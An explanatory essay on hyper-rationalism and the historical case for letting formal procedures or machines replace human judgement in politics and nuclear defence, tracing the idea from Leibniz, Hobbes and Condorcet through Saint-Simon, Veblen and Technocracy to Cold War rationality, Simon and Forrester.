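# Hyper-rationalism and the idea that machines should replace human judgement in politics and defence

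## What was the case for letting machines decide?

Hyper-rationalism is the belief that formal reasoning can settle questions that in fact also need judgement, values or consent. Critics use the word, but no movement took it as a name. Calling someone a hyper-rationalist implies that they relied on calculation where more was needed. Whether that criticism is fair depends on the case.

In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped that people who disagreed would one day sit down and calculate the answer. The nuclear arsenals that the United States and the Soviet Union built after 1945 gave people a new reason to want this. A number of American mathematicians, economists and political scientists came to fear that human minds were too slow and too biased to manage the weapons safely. Some hoped that a computer could take over part of the decision-making by following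 a fixed procedure.

Two ideas from nuclear strategy explain much of the urgency. The first is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would make it not worthwhile. The second is that the threat works only if the other side believes it, which is a problem when carrying it out would mean a war that destroys both countries.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. It saves missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy on the ground. But an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, which limits the time for detecting the attack, checking the warning and deciding whether to fire. A false alarm that nobody catches in that time would start a nuclear war.

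### What the label covers

Hyper-rationalism is a much stronger position than ordinary rationality. A general who counts the enemy's bombers before deciding how many fighters to buy is acting rationally. He becomes a hyper-rationalist if he thinks he could work out whether the war is worth fighting by a longer calculation of the same kind.

Technocracy concerns who governs, and replaces elected or customary authority with technical experts or their methods. Technocrats may rely entirely on trained judgement, as central bankers and senior engineers often do, while hyper-rationalists may not want experts in office because they think a sufficiently exact procedure would make expert judgement unnecessary too. The two often went together at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that worked largely for the US Air Force. András Szalai uses the related term "defense rationalism" for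 the ideas that took hold there in his dissertation on RAND's research on bombing, deterrence and limited war between 1948 and 1963.

Hyper-rationalism is also distinct from the use of computers. Using a computer to work out a missile's path need not be hyper-rationalist, since everyone agrees that this is a matter of calculation. Someone who decides a prisoner's parole by adding up points on a printed form may be a hyper-rationalist without using a computer.

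The social theorist Jon Elster uses a similar term, hyperrationality, for something else. In *Rationality and behavior*, Elster (2015) defines it as the propensity to search for the decision that would be optimal if deciding used no resources, had no side effects and took no time from other activities. A shopper who drives from store to store to find the lowest price may spend more on travel than the bargain saves. A court that investigates at length which parent is fitter to have custody may harm the child in the process, and Elster suggests that flipping a coin might serve the child better.

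Elster objects to too much deliberation, whereas the objection to hyper-rationalism as defined above is that it applies the wrong method to the question. The two objections can conflict, because Elster's remedy here is a coin toss, which is itself a mechanical procedure. An advocate of automatic missile launch could borrow his reasoning and argue that, with warheads half an hour away, time spent deliberating could do great harm.

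### Cold War rationality

Historians call the mid-century form of this outlook "Cold War rationality". Its ideal, from about 1945 to the early 1980s, was reasoning by formal rules that people or machines could apply mechanically. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston and colleagues, 2013), the main account, argues that in the two decades after the Second World War scholars in many fields remade human reason as "rationality", a finite, well-defined set of rules that left nothing to judgement. The same rules were meant to apply to business firms, chess players, parents and nuclear superpowers.

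The publisher's summary of *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* describes the ideal as optimising, formal, algorithmic and mechanical. In *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, the political theorist S. M. Amadae (2018) considers a traveller who can either visit Singapore for certain or take a ticket with a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo. Suppose she values London at 100, Singapore at 50 and Cairo at 0. The ticket is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20, so she should go to Singapore. The method is optimising because it picks the option with the highest value, and formal because the arithmetic would be the same whatever the outcomes were, including a victory, a truce and a defeat in place of the three cities.

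The other two adjectives concern how someone carries the method out. An algorithmic rule is an instruction so exact that anyone, or a machine, gets the same result from the same input without understanding it. Amadae gives four criteria, which come from the mathematical theory of computation:

1. A finite set of precise instructions, in a finite set of symbols, states the procedure.
2. If nobody makes a slip, it always gives the same result in a limited number of steps.
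3. A human being could complete it without a machine.
4. The person calculating needs no grasp of what the instructions mean.

The traveller's sum passes all four, but it does not provide the 100, the 50 or the 0. The Cold War rationalists tended to respond to such gaps by asking for more rules. Jacob Marschak, an economist at the University of Chicago, wanted additional postulates that would extend logic and arithmetic to decisions under uncertainty. Such postulates can require a person's preferences to be consistent, but consistent preferences may still be terrible.

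In older ideas of reason, this work belonged to judgement, the ability to see what a general principle requires in a particular case. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, "rule" in the major European languages chiefly meant a model until the mid-nineteenth century, a sense that went back to the sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, a model for the life of monks. Following a model takes judgement, because a person has to work out how it fits the circumstances. Even mathematicians deferred to this kind of judgement. In *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, Daston told Jack Gross (2020) that when eighteenth-century probability theory gave a result that a reasonable person would reject, the theory had to change. By the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman instead took probability theory as the standard and found human reasoning at fault.

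Daston says in *What Are Rules For?*, her interview with John Ishan Desai-Geller, that rigid rules became attractive at that moment because of the nuclear standoff. An opponent had to be able to predict the response to every move, and the response had to follow automatically. On this view, a mechanical rule was useful for deterrence whether or not it produced wiser decisions, because a threat that nobody can call off is easier to believe. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, in its account of the working group that wrote the book, also cites lavish funding, new institutions such as RAND and the fear of annihilation.

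In *The historical contingency of rationality*, a review of the book, the historian of science Jeroen van Dongen (2014) still finds the rise of Cold War rationality largely unexplained, since its methods had so few successes as guides to action. He suggests that officials may have liked the conclusions more than the reasoning. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), chaired an Air Force committee that recommended long-range nuclear missiles in 1954, and powerful people listened to him. The physicist Niels Bohr argued for openness about nuclear knowledge and lost his access to them. Van Dongen offers this only as a hypothesis, and two careers cannot establish it. If he is right, the prestige of calculation in these years is weak evidence that the calculations were any good.

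### Advising, recommending, acting

"Letting machines decide" can mean any of three degrees of delegation, and an argument that justifies a modest degree may not justify a bolder one.

A machine is *advising* when it supplies information and people do the rest. Between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, American political scientists and computer specialists developed the Crisis Early Warning and Monitoring System to forecast international conflicts earlier and more accurately than human analysts, according to the abstract of a journal article by Joy Rohde (Ford School of Public Policy, 2018). Officials still had to decide what to do about a forecast.

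A machine is *recommending* when it proposes a decision. For example, an air-defence computer might match each incoming bomber with a fighter and show the match to an officer, who can accept or refuse it.

A machine is *acting* when it carries out a decision without further human approval. The same computer would be acting if it sent the fighter or fired a missile by itself. Amadae describes the extreme case, in which military commanders could in principle reduce command to a set of instructions for every conceivable circumstance. The instructions would still run with no human decision-maker consciously present.

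The difference between a machine that recommends and one that acts depends partly on how much time people have to review its proposals. An officer with an hour can look for reasons to reject a proposal, but one with two minutes and no other source of information may approve whatever appears on the screen, which makes his approval little safeguard against a bad recommendation.

### The argument in five premises

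No single author set out the whole case for the machine. Put together from what different people feared and hoped, it runs as follows:

1. Nuclear war leaves no room for error.
2. Human judgement errs under haste, stress and rivalry.
3. A formal procedure errs less.
4. A machine can carry out the procedure faster than people can, and without interests of its own.
5. Those affected by the result have reason to accept it.

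The conclusion is that a machine should make the decision. The first three premises support only the use of a procedure, which a committee could follow by hand. Premise 4 introduces the machine. Premise 5 is needed because having the correct answer does not give anyone the right to impose it.

The fear in premise 1 was widely shared. Erickson and colleagues describe people who worried constantly about a war that began by accident, misunderstanding or lunacy. Anna Grutza, a historian of the Cold War, quotes the book's description of choices "too consequential to be left to human reason alone". Small risks also accumulate. If the chance of a war by mistake were 1 per cent each year (an invented figure), the chance over fifty years would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). A procedure that halved the yearly risk would bring the total down to about 22 per cent, which would be a huge improvement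 but still far from safe. Premise 1 therefore also counts against machines, because if there is no room for error, a machine that errs less than people do may still err too much.

The RAND mathematician Merrill Flood found an example supporting premise 2 in his own family. According to Erickson and colleagues, in 1952 he offered his three teenage children a babysitting job by reverse auction, in which the lowest bid wins. He let them form coalitions to improve their collective position and asked them to report how they reached agreement. After a week they had reached none, and the winning bid was ninety cents, which was grossly irrational by Flood's calculation of the pay-offs. He compared the size of their error with that of mature nations at war that cannot agree to split the difference.

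The story is thin evidence about superpowers. It also depends on Flood's table of pay-offs covering everything the children wanted, and one of them may simply have wanted to beat the others. But it does show how readily a RAND analyst moved from reasoning about a family quarrel to reasoning about a war, on the assumption that one standard of rationality fitted both.

Premise 3, on which the argument probably depends most, is a comparison, so supporting it would require the error rates of a procedure and of people on the same task. According to Erickson and colleagues, the Cold War rationalists shared a weaker assumption, that rationality, whatever it was, could be stated as algorithmic rules. A person could believe that and still expect a particular set of rules to do badly. By the early 1950s Flood himself doubted that game theory applied to much beyond trivial parlour games. Daston raised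 a more general objection with Gross: no rule can provide for every case to which it will be applied. Nuclear crises are rare and unlike one another, so a rule for handling them is hard to test beforehand.

Nobody seriously disputes the first half of premise 4, that machines calculate faster. The second half is weaker. A computer has no career or country to protect, but the people who program it do, and their choices remain in the program however impartially the machine runs it.

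Premise 5 gets the least attention, though the old hope of settling disputes by calculation already assumed it. Leibniz's disputants both agree to calculate. Daston's remarks to Desai-Geller about medieval Venice suggest what happens without such agreement. Under the city's laws against luxurious dress, an enslaved person could win freedom by reporting an owner whose satin sleeves were too wide, yet people went on dressing as they liked. Daston concludes that rules need some acceptance as norms before they create the intended order. That acceptance is harder to secure between hostile states. Van Dongen points out that American strategists assumed Soviet leaders would reason by the same logical schemes, although Cold War rationality was hardly a prevailing norm in the Soviet Union.

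Few people held all five premises. Erickson and colleagues insist that the Cold War rationalists were not a school, and list their disagreements. The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon opposed economists who wanted every choice to be optimal. He built his theory of bounded rationality on minds with limited time, knowledge and computing power. The strategist Thomas Schelling doubted that it was much use to model strategic decisions as games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. RAND was also divided. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of its war games, describes how the mathematicians and the social scientists built rival versions of a "Cold War Game" in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians' version failed because they could not turn human behaviour into usable numbers.

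Many of those who turned to computers wanted them only to advise. Rohde, in *People of the Machine*, finds that the international-relations experts who built computer systems for American foreign policy from the 1950s feared that human reason might not be enough in a nuclear-armed world, but did not set out to replace people with machines. They could accept the first two premises and still want a person to make the decision.

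## Where did the hope of settling politics by calculation come from?

The hope that calculation could settle political disputes is nearly three centuries older than Cold War computers. It grew out of envy of mathematics, where two people who get different answers can redo the sum and find the mistake. Leibniz wanted arguments about law, morals and politics to work the same way. Later thinkers gave up the search for a universal method but kept the idea that people trained in exact subjects could do better than politicians.

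### Leibniz's language for reasoning

In *The True Method*, a short paper probably written in 1677, Leibniz argued that mathematicians avoid lasting error because they can test their results easily. His example was the claim that 1,677 × 365 = 612,105. People would check this on paper rather than by making 365 piles of 1,677 stones. One way is "casting out nines", which means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit is left. Here 1,677 gives 3 and 365 gives 5, and their product, 15, reduces to 6. The answer, 612,105, also reduces to 6, so it passes. The test misses some errors (612,150 would also pass), but it catches most and needs only pen and ink.

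Leibniz noticed that people could check a calculation using only its symbols, without examining the things they stood for. Political arguments had no such test, so even people who reached the truth could not persuade everyone else. He proposed inventing symbols that would express every thought as exactly as numerals express numbers. Anyone could then check an argument by working through the symbols again.

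The project had two parts. The universal characteristic was the set of symbols, with a sign for each simple idea and combinations of signs for complex ones. Li (2023), in *Operatio per characteres*, describes its basis as a "catalogue of elementary thoughts". The *calculus ratiocinator*, or reasoning calculus, was the set of rules for working with the symbols. In papers of 1679 Leibniz tried using numbers as the signs. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human being", defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. The statement "every human being is an animal" is true because 6 can be divided exactly by 2.

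A clerk could do that division without knowing what the 6 stood for. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012; first published in 1901) shows that Leibniz intended this. Leibniz thought the mind too weak to follow a long argument while attending to the meaning of every word, and he wanted a mechanical guide that even the dullest person could use. He compared the usual philosophical advice, to think clearly and go step by step, with telling someone crossing a bridge at night to walk straight ahead. His symbols would serve as the bridge's parapets. This mechanical guide is very close to the algorithmic rule of the Cold War rationalists.

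Leibniz expected two philosophers who disagreed to sit down at their abacuses and say "Let us calculate!" But he always added that the method would settle only what reasoning could establish from the information given. Experience had to supply the facts, and where there were too few, as he expected in politics and medicine, the calculation would show which conclusion was most probable.

That proviso covers missing facts, but it covers disagreement about values less easily. Before anyone could calculate whether a war was just, someone would have to break "just" into simpler ideas and give each one a sign in Leibniz's language, which he never completed. Two people who disagree about the war may well disagree about what those simpler ideas are, and they would have to settle that before they could start calculating.

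### A proof about the Polish throne

Leibniz had already tried to prove a political conclusion when he was twenty-two. King John II Casimir of Poland abdicated in 1668, and the nobility, which elected the country's kings, had to choose a successor. The candidates included Charles of Lorraine, the French Prince of Condé, a son of the Russian tsar and the German duke Philip William of Neuburg. Many nobles wanted a "Piast", a member of one of Poland's own aristocratic families. Leibniz's patron, Baron von Boineburg, supported Philip William and had Leibniz write the case for electing him.

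*Leibniz's Model of Political Thinking* (Voisé, 1967) analyses the resulting book, which Leibniz wrote under the name of an invented Lithuanian and which runs to about 350 pages. In the foreword he complained that people had exact proofs about the motion of a clock but only rhetoric about the welfare of nations. He set out sixty propositions and supported them with examples from Polish history and chains of syllogisms, in which the conclusion of one step becomes a premise of the next. At the end he rejected the Russian candidate, the French candidate and any Piast, and recommended Philip William.

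One of the propositions is that the good of Poland is the same as the good of its nobility. Slightly condensed, the proof runs:

1. The nobility by right controls the votes in the Diet, Poland's parliament, and therefore controls the Diet.
2. The Diet represents the state, so the nobility by right controls the state.
3. Whoever controls the state in this way holds the state's rights.
4. Those rights include the state's legal personality.
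5. So the nobility has taken on the legal personality of the state.
6. Those who share one personality share one good.

Voisé finds that step 5 follows from step 4 only if whoever has a person in their power becomes one with that person. Leibniz left this premise out, and Voisé calls it at least dubious. A guardian, for example, may control everything a child owns and still have interests opposed to the child's. The premise mattered a great deal in a country where most people were not nobles.

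Because Leibniz wrote his argument out in steps, Voisé could show exactly where it failed, which would be much harder with a speech. This is an advantage of formal argument, but adding the missing premise would only make the proof valid. A reader who thought the premise false would still have no reason to accept the conclusion.

Leibniz was also writing for a client. He knew whom he was supposed to recommend before he wrote the first proposition, and could choose premises that led to that candidate. The form of a proof does not prevent this, so a writer employed by the tsar could have produced an equally orderly book arguing for the tsar's son.

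In 1669 the electors chose Michał Korybut Wiśniowiecki, a Polish aristocrat and so the kind of king Leibniz had argued against. A delay at the printer's in Königsberg had held Leibniz's book back until after the election, so the result does not show that the nobles rejected his proof. The election was also not a fair test of the universal language, because that language did not exist. Leibniz was still arguing in ordinary Latin, with words such as "honour" and "power" that readers could take in several ways.

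### Hobbes and the disputed sum

Hobbes had already described reasoning as a kind of arithmetic in *Leviathan* (1651), where he defined reason as "nothing but reckoning", the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names. In his account, logicians add two statements to make a syllogism, writers on politics add up agreements to find out what people owe one another, and lawyers add laws to facts. Leibniz admired Hobbes and adopted much of this view.

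In the same chapter, however, Hobbes noted that even expert arithmeticians make mistakes. When two people dispute an account, each believes his own reasoning is right, and neither can prove it by pointing to that reasoning. Counting supporters does not help either, since many people can approve a wrong sum. Unless the two agree to accept the decision of an arbitrator or judge, they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided. Hobbes compared people who demand that "right reason" decide, but mean their own reason, to card players who want the suit they hold most of to be trumps.

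Hobbes's argument answers Leibniz's, although Hobbes wrote first. Leibniz thought the calculation itself would end the quarrel, so the two parties could do without a friend at the table. Hobbes thought they needed a third person, whose authority comes from their agreement to abide by his decision and not from being better at sums than they are.

Leibniz had a partial reply, which was that his tests were easy to carry out. If anyone can recheck each step, an honest opponent will soon see the error, and far fewer disputes will need a judge. That works for mistakes in calculation, but much less well for disputes about what the words mean. Hobbes thought political words especially unreliable, because one man calls cruelty what another calls justice.

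A test also cannot make people honest about a result that harms them. Hobbes had explained in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* in 1640 that mathematics causes few disputes because nobody's interests depend on how lines and figures compare. Politics deals with people's rights and profits, and people reject reason whenever it goes against them. On this view, mathematicians agree partly because they have so little to lose, and giving politicians a mathematical notation would not change what they had at stake.

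Hobbes believed he had found the foundations of a science of politics. Within a state, a sovereign would settle disputes, and everyone had to accept the sovereign's decision. But in the *Elements* he left it to others to work out disputes between sovereigns, who have no such judge above them. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position after 1945. Hobbes's argument does not rule out a machine as arbitrator, but both governments would have had to agree beforehand to obey it, and no calculation could produce that agreement.

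### Condorcet and the arithmetic of voting

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, used calculation differently, to ask how likely a group was to reach the correct answer by voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the theorem he published in 1785, which concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and is almost certain to be right with enough voters.

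Take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, a little more often than any one voter. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98 per cent. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers the figure further. People can therefore use the theorem to argue for democracy or for rule by a few experts, depending on how often they think voters are right.

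Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. It means that one voter being right does not change the chance that the next one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee independence, because voters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same witness or share the same training. If all three voters believe one report, and the report is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter.

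Shared evidence also limits how often a very large group can be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in the rest. Each voter is right 70 per cent of the time when it is sound and 20 per cent of the time when it misleads, which averages 60 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). But a huge electorate will nearly always be right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it misleads. Its majority can therefore never be right much more than 80 per cent of the time, however many people vote. The same limit would apply to a panel of military advisers who all read the same intelligence, if it was sometimes faulty.

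The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. A jury has one, because the accused either committed the crime or did not. It is much less clear that a parliament has one when it decides how much freedom to give up for safety.

### Administration in place of politics

Henri de Saint-Simon, a French aristocrat who survived the Terror of the 1790s, cared more about who governed than about how people voted. In a parable of 1819, he imagined that France suddenly lost its three thousand best scientists, artists, engineers, farmers and manufacturers, and said the country would become a body without a soul. He then imagined that it lost thirty thousand others instead, including the royal family, the ministers, the senior judges and the richest landowners. He said the French would be sorry, because they were kind, but the state would suffer no political harm. He concluded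 that the wrong people were in charge. He proposed that engineers and artists should draw up public projects, scientists should examine them and the leaders of industry should carry them out.

Books about Saint-Simon usually sum up his aim as replacing the government of men with the administration of things, though it is doubtful that he coined the phrase. WORLD's *Of things and men*, an article on the historian Ben Kafka's study of the phrase, says only that people attribute the words to Saint-Simon and that his admirers spread the principle. Saint-Simon's secretary Auguste Comte used similar words in 1822, when he wrote of the government of things replacing that of men. Friedrich Engels later made the phrase famous among Marxists. He credited Saint-Simon with the idea and used it to describe how the state would die out once there were no classes to hold down.

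Kafka's study, *The Administration of Things*, quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin on the assumption behind the phrase. When people agree about ends, Berlin argued, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those, as they settle arguments between engineers or doctors. Once a town has decided to build a bridge, for example, an engineer should decide how thick the cables are. But Saint-Simon's scheme works for a whole country only if its people already agree on what they want built and on who will lose their houses to make room for it.

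Comte, who later founded the philosophy of positivism, argued in 1822 that once politics became a science, citizens would trust its experts as they already trusted astronomers and physicists. Nobody claims freedom of conscience in those fields, he wrote, because it would be absurd not to trust what competent people have established. The comparison assumes that political science would one day have results as secure as those of astronomy. It also leaves out the difference Hobbes had pointed out, since political conclusions, unlike an astronomer's, can take away people's property.

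Hayek's *The Counter-Revolution of Science* traces this confidence to the École Polytechnique, the Paris engineering school where Comte had studied. But Comte himself did not believe in settling politics by calculation, and he thought Condorcet's attempt to apply probability to social questions was a serious mistake. He was a technocrat who wanted to give authority to trained minds rather than to a formula.

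### Engineers and airmen

A century later the American economist Thorstein Veblen gave the experts a motive for taking over. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) he argued that businessmen deliberately held production down, which he called sabotage, because full output would push prices below a profitable level. He thought modern industry had become one interlocking system that only its engineers understood, and that they could run it at full capacity if the owners got out of the way. The engineers were a tiny fraction of the population, but by striking they could bring the country to a halt, and a "soviet of technicians" could then take charge. Veblen added, with some irony, that the owners had nothing to fear just yet, because the engineers were well paid and showed no wish to revolt.

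Veblen's argument is strongest where output can be measured. An engineer can say how much steel a mill could produce, but cannot tell from knowing how the mill works whether the country needs more steel or shorter working hours.

The Technocracy movement tried to replace money. Its leader, Howard Scott, had belonged to the circle of engineers around Veblen, and in 1932 he and a group at Columbia University began a survey of energy use in American industry. The Depression had left factories idle while people went hungry, which made the price system look absurd. The technocrats proposed to measure everything by the energy needed to produce it. Engineers would work out how much energy the continent could use in a period, subtract what industry and public services required, and divide the rest equally among all adults as certificates.

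If each adult received certificates for 10,000 units of energy for the year, a coat that took 50 units to make would cost 50 units. Nobody could lend the certificates or give them away, and any left over expired at the end of the period, so nobody could have built up a fortune or fallen into debt. But two coats that took equal energy to make would have the same price even if everybody wanted one and nobody wanted the other. And before engineers could divide up the certificates, somebody had to decide how much energy should go to hospitals, roads and the army, a decision they could not calculate from the energy accounts.

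Newspapers covered the movement heavily for a few months. Then, early in 1933, reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his engineering qualifications. Columbia dropped the project, and his colleagues split into rival groups. Historians have often said that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal ended the movement by offering practical help sooner. William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), argued instead that the technocrats failed because they never worked out how to get power; they despised elections and expected the price system to collapse by itself. The two explanations fit together quite well, since the technocrats were waiting for a collapse and the New Deal began to relieve the crisis.

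In his novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), H. G. Wells imagined how technicians could seize power. The book is written as a history from the future. War and plague have destroyed the old governments, and the airmen and technicians who run what is left of the world's transport form a single authority. They control trade and can reach any place quickly, so local rulers cannot hold out. When some resist, the airmen drop a gas that puts them to sleep. They abolish national sovereignty, suppress the churches and rule as a dictatorship for decades, until a later generation removes them peacefully because the world no longer needs them.

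Wells connected technical rule directly with world peace, which Veblen and Scott had not done. He also admitted that such rule would have to be imposed. His airmen win because they have the aeroplanes, not because their calculations persuade anyone, and consent comes generations later, after they have controlled everyone's education. The peaceful ending is the least convincing part, since the only evidence that such rulers would step down is Wells's own story. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott later attacked this habit of treating politics as a branch of engineering.

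### What the computer added

In all these schemes people did the calculating, and "computer" was a job title. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced an enormous set of mathematical tables by having a few mathematicians choose the formulas and dozens of less educated workers do the additions and subtractions. Leibniz had shown the Royal Society a model of a multiplying machine in 1673, but such machines still needed someone to enter each number and decide what to do next.

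Human computers were slow. In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson estimated that it would take 64,000 of them, working together, to calculate the world's weather as fast as it happened. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946, could calculate the path of a shell in about thirty seconds, while a person with a desk calculator needed about twenty hours. Nobody working at human speed could have calculated a response to a missile that arrived in half an hour.

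The computer also changed who would hold power. Until then, rule by calculation had meant rule by people who could calculate, such as Veblen's engineers, who could go on strike, or Wells's airmen, who could become tyrants. A stored program could carry out a long procedure without a staff of calculators, who might refuse an order or pursue their own interests. In 1948 the French friar Dominique Dubarle asked in *Le Monde* whether a machine might one day govern.

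## Why were human minds thought too limited to keep the peace?

Premise 2 of the argument for the machine is that human judgement errs under haste, stress and rivalry. After 1945, some people supported it by pointing to the bomb and the politicians who controlled it. Herbert Simon and the engineer Jay Forrester offered theories about what a mind can work out, and psychologists counted how often experts' predictions came true. The psychologists had by far the best evidence, but most of it came from clinics, prisons and colleges, where the same kind of case turns up thousands of times.

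### Einstein's appeal and the shrinking warning time

In May 1946 Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans asking for money to teach the public about atomic energy. In its best-known sentence, quoted in Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video* (2023), he wrote that the atom's power had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". He expected a catastrophe if people's thinking did not change.

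Einstein thought that people were reasoning about the bomb in terms of rival nations, and that they could learn to stop. He did not want calculation to replace thinking. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, he believed the only way out of the threat of nuclear war was a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war. In a fund-raising letter in January 1947, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he chaired, told readers that nobody could control the bomb without the understanding and insistence of the world's peoples.

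That kind of learning takes years, and the time for a decision in a crisis was getting much shorter. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, only an aircraft could have carried one to the United States, and the flight would have taken many hours. The intercontinental missile cut this to about half an hour, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in perhaps ten or fifteen minutes. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers need ten minutes to detect and confirm an attack, five to reach the president and five to get his order to the missile crews. The president then has ten minutes to decide if the warning comes half an hour ahead, and no time at all if it comes fifteen minutes ahead.

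### The mind as a source of danger

Erickson and colleagues called the third chapter of *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* "Saving the Planet from Nuclear Weapons and the Human Mind", which treats the mind as a danger comparable to the weapons. A frightened or exhausted leader might misread a warning, and one who hated the enemy might not believe a sincere offer. In a passage that Amadae quotes, they say that rationality defined by algorithms appealed because it left out the personalities, histories and prejudices of decision-makers.

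The Harvard social psychologist Robert Freed Bales tried to take personality out of group decisions. According to van Dongen, he put three or four people in a room full of recording equipment while an observer sorted everything they did into twelve categories, such as "Agrees", "Gives Opinion" and "Shows Antagonism". Bales concluded that small groups pass through the same phases, first orientation, then evaluation, then control. The Air Force paid him to work at RAND on standardising how it processed information, and he believed his scheme also described air defence, in which people watch the sky, identify an aircraft and manage the response. But an observer using his categories could record that somebody disagreed, not whether that person was right, which a commander would most need to know.

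Tversky and Kahneman found people departing from formal rules of reasoning, as did researchers who described groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress its own doubts. Van Dongen points out that the view that good reasoning could have standards other than logic and algorithms spread only in the 1980s. People seem to make more or fewer errors depending on the standard used. A president who had threatened to retaliate, but held back once enemy missiles were on their way because the threat had already failed, would be departing from his strategy, yet many people would think he had made the right decision.

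Political psychologists still doubt the assumptions of nuclear strategy. McDermott (2026) argues that deterrence has always relied on beliefs about human psychology that are dubious at best and false at worst, including the belief that leaders are rational. She expects hypersonic missiles and artificial intelligence to increase the time pressure. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of how individuals think about nuclear strikes under different wartime outcomes, finds that people have no general approach to using the weapons and that much depends on the context and the person. These findings support premise 2, but they would also be a problem for anyone programming a machine to choose between threats, because the program would have to predict how an enemy leader would react.

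### Simon's bounded rationality

In papers of the mid-1950s, Simon pointed out that economists described a chooser who knows every option, can work out the consequences of each and picks the best. Real people cannot do that, even when fear and hatred play no part. Bounded rationality is his account of how they choose anyway. Usually they *satisfice*, his word for going through the options one by one and taking the first that is good enough.

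Suppose a foreign minister has an hour to answer an ultimatum. Her staff have drafted six replies, and she needs fifteen minutes to think each one through. If she did, she would score them as follows (the figures are invented):

| Reply | Score out of 100 | Minutes used by then |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 |
| B | 55 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 45 |
| D | 30 | 60 |
| E | 85 | 75 |
| F | 60 | 90 |

She would have to examine all six replies to be sure of finding the best, which would take ninety minutes and make her miss the deadline. If she decides beforehand to accept the first reply that scores 65 or more, she stops at C with fifteen minutes to spare and never finds out that E was better. If she held out for 80, she would reach the end of the hour without an acceptable reply. Simon expected people to lower their standard when a search goes badly, and she could then go back to C.

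The minister has chosen sensibly, even though she missed the best answer. She didn't have time to examine all six replies, and calming her down or replacing her with someone less biased would not change that. A computer that needed one second for each reply could examine all six and choose E. However, the minister spends most of her fifteen minutes deciding what a reply is worth, and somebody would still have to do that for the computer.

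Computers are also bounded. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games of chess. A machine that examined a billion of them every second would need far longer than the age of the universe to finish. Simon and Allen Newell therefore wrote programs that used rules of thumb to search only the promising moves, much as people do. Simon's theory is a good reason to give a hurried minister a computer, but it does not imply that the computer would find the best reply to an ultimatum, whose possible replies are not listed in advance.

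### Forrester and the housing that made a city poorer

Simon's minister can at least work out what a reply will lead to, given time to think. Forrester, who had led the building of the early Whirlwind computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believed that people often could not do this in social affairs, however long they had. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued that evolution had not prepared the mind for systems with many feedback loops. A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to its own beginning, as when a heater warms a room until the thermostat switches the heater off.

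Forrester thought people usually got the parts of a system right. In the troubled companies he advised, managers could say accurately what they were doing and why. They went wrong in predicting how all their policies would work together. He would build a computer model from one person's assumptions and adjust it until that person accepted every one of them. The model then usually behaved in a way that person had not expected. In many of the companies, the managers' remedy was causing the problem, and they applied more of it as the problem grew.

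Some people objected that nobody knew enough about society to model it. Forrester answered that lawmakers already used models in their heads, which nobody else could inspect. He asked how people who knew too little to write down a model could know enough to pass a law.

His example of low-cost housing came from a model of a city that he built after discussions with John F. Collins, a former mayor of Boston. The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971) describes how the housing programme fails over fifty simulated years:

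1. With money from a higher level of government, the city sets out to build homes each year for 5 per cent of its "underemployed", Forrester's term for its poorest class of workers.
2. The building work creates some jobs, but the homes take up land that new businesses could have used.
3. Poor people elsewhere learn that the city has cheap housing, and move in.
4. The city has to spend more on its new residents, so it raises taxes, which discourages businesses further. Skilled workers leave.
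5. More people now compete for fewer jobs, and they need more cheap housing.

Shortages of land and labour limited construction in the model to 2.5 per cent a year, but the programme still did more damage than the three others Forrester tried: public jobs, training and financial aid. He recommended demolishing some of the cheap housing to make room for industry.

Suppose, for example, that a city has 10,000 poor households and 8,000 jobs for them, so 80 per cent have work. The city builds 1,000 homes, which attract 1,000 more poor households and displace businesses that employed 200 people. There are now 7,800 jobs for 11,000 households, so only 71 per cent have work.

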